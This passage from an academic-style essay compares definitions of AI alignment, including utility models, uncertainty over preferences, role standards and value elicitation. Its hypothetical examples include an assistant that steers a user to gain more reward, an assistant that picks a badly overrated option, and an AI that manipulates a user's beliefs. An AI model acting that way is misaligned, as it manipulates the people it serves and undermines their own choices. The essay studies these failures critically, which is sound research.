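where s is the floor area in square metres and t is the commute in minutes. In fact, each extra minute bothers her slightly more than the one before, and the true value is

s − t − 0.01(t − 10)(t − 40).

Among the flats she has seen, the two formulas never differ by more than 2.25, so she loses at most the equivalent of 2.25 square metres by trusting the model. Then the assistant widens its search to the whole country and finds a large farmhouse three hours away.

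| Option | Model's value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Best flat in the original range (70 m², 10 minutes) | 60 | 60 |
| Worst flat in the original range (40 m², 40 minutes) | 0 | 0 |
| Farmhouse (300 m², 180 minutes) | 120 | −118 |

The assistant picks the farmhouse, which is worse for her than any flat in the original range. Because the assistant picks whatever the model rates highest, a wider search makes it more likely to pick an option that the model badly overrates. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers a more severe case, in which the model leaves out some things a person cares about.

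The defence therefore works best when the assistant chooses from options like those the person has already chosen among. *Beyond Preferences* makes a similar distinction. It accepts that a badly learned reward can do harm even in a system with a narrow task, but argues that the harm will usually stay within that task.

### Uncertainty about the utility

An assistant can also protect the woman by treating her utility function as uncertain. Like the robot in the paperclip example, it can give each candidate function a probability and maximize the average weighted by those probabilities.

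Suppose the assistant gives probability p to the second formula and 1 − p to the first. The farmhouse is then worth 120 − 238p on average, and a flat of 60 square metres with a 20-minute commute is worth 40 + 2p. The assistant chooses the flat only if p is above one third. Her past choices can hardly determine p, because both formulas predict almost the same choices among ordinary flats. It has to come from the designer's assumptions about people. But an uncertain assistant can still see that the formulas' values for the farmhouse differ by 238, and ask her before signing anything.

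This protection fails if no candidate is close to the truth. If the assistant considers only formulas in which a minute of commuting offsets between 0.9 and 1.1 square metres, the farmhouse is worth at least 102 under all of them. The assistant is then confident about the wrong choice, even though it is uncertain about the exact value.

Uncertainty about a person's utility function is a good response to not knowing it, but it doesn't help if the person has no such function. For example, the woman choosing between a teaching job, T, and a law job with a higher salary, L+, cannot rank them. An assistant that gives each of her two functions a 50% chance values T at 7.5 and L+ at 8.5, and accepts the law job. That is a reasonable bet if she has a ranking that the assistant doesn't know. If she is torn, both functions describe her correctly, and 50% isn't the probability of anything. As with the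 worst-case rule, the result also depends on how the two functions are scaled, which her preferences don't determine.

The assistant could also assign some probability to her having no ranking. It would then need a rule for that case, as it would if it were matching a set of utility functions.

### Standards for a role

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, who wrote *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, want a different target altogether. They reject four theses that they think most alignment research relies on:

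1. People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences as far as possible, and a utility function can represent those preferences.
2. A rational agent maximizes expected utility, and engineers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI aligned with one person acts to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. An AI aligned with several people does the same for their combined preferences.

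The utility-equivalence definition is a version of the third thesis. Zhi-Xuan and her co-authors object that preferences are not basic, because people form them from reasons and values. A ranking leaves the reasons out. Suppose the flat-hunter prefers a quiet flat because she is studying for an exam in June. An assistant that knows only her ranking will keep looking for quiet flats in July, when that reason no longer applies.

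They also cite Cettolin and Riedl, and Nielsen and Rigotti, as showing that incomplete preferences are "not just possible, but actual". That is probably right, but the experiments provide little evidence of how common such preferences are. The argument about reasons doesn't depend on these experiments, since it would apply even to someone with a complete ranking.

Their alternative is to align an AI with standards suited to its role, which the people affected should negotiate. For a general assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant, which does not presume to know what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is better. It lets her values change without manipulating them, and it may refuse to help her harm others. It might arrange for the woman with two job offers to visit the school, then leave the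 decision to her. Steering her towards the law firm because a model scored it higher would be a failure, even if she later liked the job.

This standard needs none of the four assumptions to hold across all of a person's preferences. But the assistant still has to learn what each user prefers to help her, and Zhi-Xuan and her co-authors accept reward functions for narrow tasks, where completeness and transitivity are reasonable assumptions. They also suggest training assistants to comply with people's judgements of good assistance, and mention RLHF as one method. Its reward model reintroduces a utility function, but this one measures what raters think of the assistant's conduct. They think RLHF already works this way, because raters usually judge how helpful or truthful an answer is, not what they would like for themselves.

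They show that giving an assistant a separate reward function for each context is not enough to make it safe. Suppose an assistant typically earns a reward of 9 when it books a trip and 5 when it looks for a flat. If it adds up its rewards over time, it gains 4 whenever it persuades the woman to ask for a trip instead of a flat. Their remedy, which builds on Elliott Thornley's work on shutdown, is to give the assistant complete preferences among outcomes that share the same sequence of contexts, but no preference between different sequences. It would then have no reliable tendency to steer her from one request to another. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into AI systems at scale.

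### Describing what a value is

A standard such as "be helpful" can be read in several ways. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) describe a student who asks an assistant for the answers to a take-home exam. Helping could mean giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without the answers. They argue that neither a ranking nor a written principle has enough structure to settle such cases reliably. They propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value, for example by requiring that it be part of living well or that it improve on an earlier value. The aim is to separate values from passing tastes, social pressure and addiction, so that an assistant does not, for example, mistake compulsive scrolling for a wish for friendship.

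Their main example is a method called Moral Graph Elicitation, which Oliver Klingefjord and others developed for groups:

1. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion.
2. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response, and records this as a value.
3. People judge whether someone would become wiser by moving from one of these values to another in that situation.
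4. An algorithm combines the judgements to find the wisest values.

In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

The fourth step brings back a ranking, although not a cardinal utility. Judgements about which value is wiser could be circular, just as preferences can, so the method needs either transitivity or a rule for breaking cycles. Two values can stay unranked, so completeness is not required. The method also needs some stability, because an AI that applies the values to new cases assumes that people would still endorse them there.

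The interviews may not supply that stability. Some participants began with an answer like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" and, after reflection, talked about helping the girl consult trusted mentors. Edelman and colleagues treat the second answer as closer to the participants' values. But the interviewer's questions may have helped create that answer, as the anchors helped create participants' answers in Ariely and colleagues' experiments. Having a second interviewer ask the same people different questions would test this, but asking them whether the process was fair does not. Edelman and colleagues list "still mostly theoretical" among the weaknesses of thick models.

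Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, also want thicker accounts of value, but they audit the field rather than offer a new definition. Of the 94 papers on value alignment they read, 79% did not say what values are, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, 87% used utility maximization, and 53% treated values as static. They collected the papers by following citations from four well-known works, most of them on learning from human feedback, which makes the figure for utility maximization less surprising.

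As an alternative, they point to anthropology, including David Graeber's suggestion that value is how people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves. This gives no way to tell when an AI has failed. The vocabulary was also hard to apply in their audit, where pairs of readers agreed only 53% of the time on whether a paper's account of values was thick or thin, and 51% on whether it treated values as static or dynamic.

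### Governing how preferences form

An interviewer that changes what people value is one case of a wider problem. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems inevitably shape what their users want, so designers should govern this influence instead of treating preferences as a fixed target. They describe a person's preferences as a state with four layers, running from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. The AI's actions and the design of its interface both change that state. The AI maximizes an estimate of the person's "true experienced well-being" within five constraints:

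- Inner coherence: the AI does not cause too much conflict between the layers.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, the person does not object too strongly to how things went.
- Bounded influence: her preferences stay close to where they would have gone under some baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: factual errors that shape her preferences do not grow.
- Empowerment: the less sure the AI is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

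The example of Bob, whom an AI could convert to conspiracy theories, shows why one constraint would not be enough. Reflective endorsement would not protect him, because he would approve of the theories once he believed them, but epistemic integrity would protect him if the theories were false.

Bounded influence is harder to get right. Kanwal and Tran measure the gap between the person's preferences and the baseline at each step, and limit both its size and its total over time. Suppose the AI introduces Bob to a sport, and his interest in it rises from 0.2 to 0.5 on some scale and stays there. The gap is 0.3 every week. If the limit on the total is 2, he exceeds it in the seventh week, although his interest has not changed since the first. A passing craze would use up less of the limit than a lasting interest that he is glad to have. The designer could choose a different baseline, such as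 what a good human coach would have done, but that choice determines which influence is acceptable. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their constraints are not the only reasonable ones, and that alignment stays underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements.

The proposal drops the assumption of stable preferences but explicitly reintroduces a utility function. It assigns a well-being number to each whole course of events, so the resulting ranking is complete and transitive. The AI needs the size of these numbers as well as their order to average over uncertain outcomes. The function is not the person's own, because it also includes "objective dimensions of human flourishing".

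### Intentions, instructions and decisions left to the principal

Other definitions do not mention a utility function. In 2018, for example, the AI researcher Paul Christiano called an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants it to do.

| An aligned AI | What counts as failure | What the principal must have |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to do what she is trying to do | Pursuing some other aim (an honest misunderstanding does not count) | An identifiable aim at the time |
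| Follows her instructions | Disobeying an instruction that it understands and can carry out | Instructions that agree, or a rule for when they conflict |
| Leaves decisions to her | Deciding for her, or making it harder for her to overrule it | The ability to choose when asked |

An intention can be much simpler than a utility function. *Beyond Preferences* notes that researchers often write intentions as reward functions, but that a logical condition or a partial plan may fit better. For example, a flat either meets the condition "a quiet flat for under €1,200 by June" or does not. The assistant needs a ranking only if several flats meet the condition, or if none does and it has to decide whether to give up the quiet, the price or the date. It then has to know the renter's trade-offs or ask about them.

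Following instructions requires the assistant to know the least about its user, but it can also serve her badly. Suppose the flat-hunter, whose preferences run in a circle, tells her assistant to make three swaps at €10 each. An obedient assistant would return her to her original flat €30 poorer, and by this definition it would not have failed. A good assistant in the sense of *Beyond Preferences* would presumably warn her first. A commenter on the forum post suggests that an AI might be entitled to resist a severely deluded person, but only by high standards that people have stated in advance.

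Training can also bring back the utility function that the definition leaves out. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions using a reward model built from ratings. Smart and colleagues quote the researchers as saying that this aligned GPT-3 with the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

Leaving decisions to the principal does not avoid all of these problems, although she needs no ranking until she chooses. An assistant that finds 3,000 flats still has to decide which ten to show her, and the order and layout of the list can change her choice. It also has to decide which questions are worth her time.

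Kanwal and Tran's idea of empowerment measures a person's control without using her preferences. Researchers often define it by how much information her actions carry about what happens next. A free choice between two jobs comes to one bit, and a free choice among 1,000 brands of printer paper comes to about ten. An assistant that maximized this measure would give her the choice of paper rather than the choice of job. To correct this, the designer would have to weight each decision by how much it matters to her, and those weights are again a cardinal measure of what she cares about.
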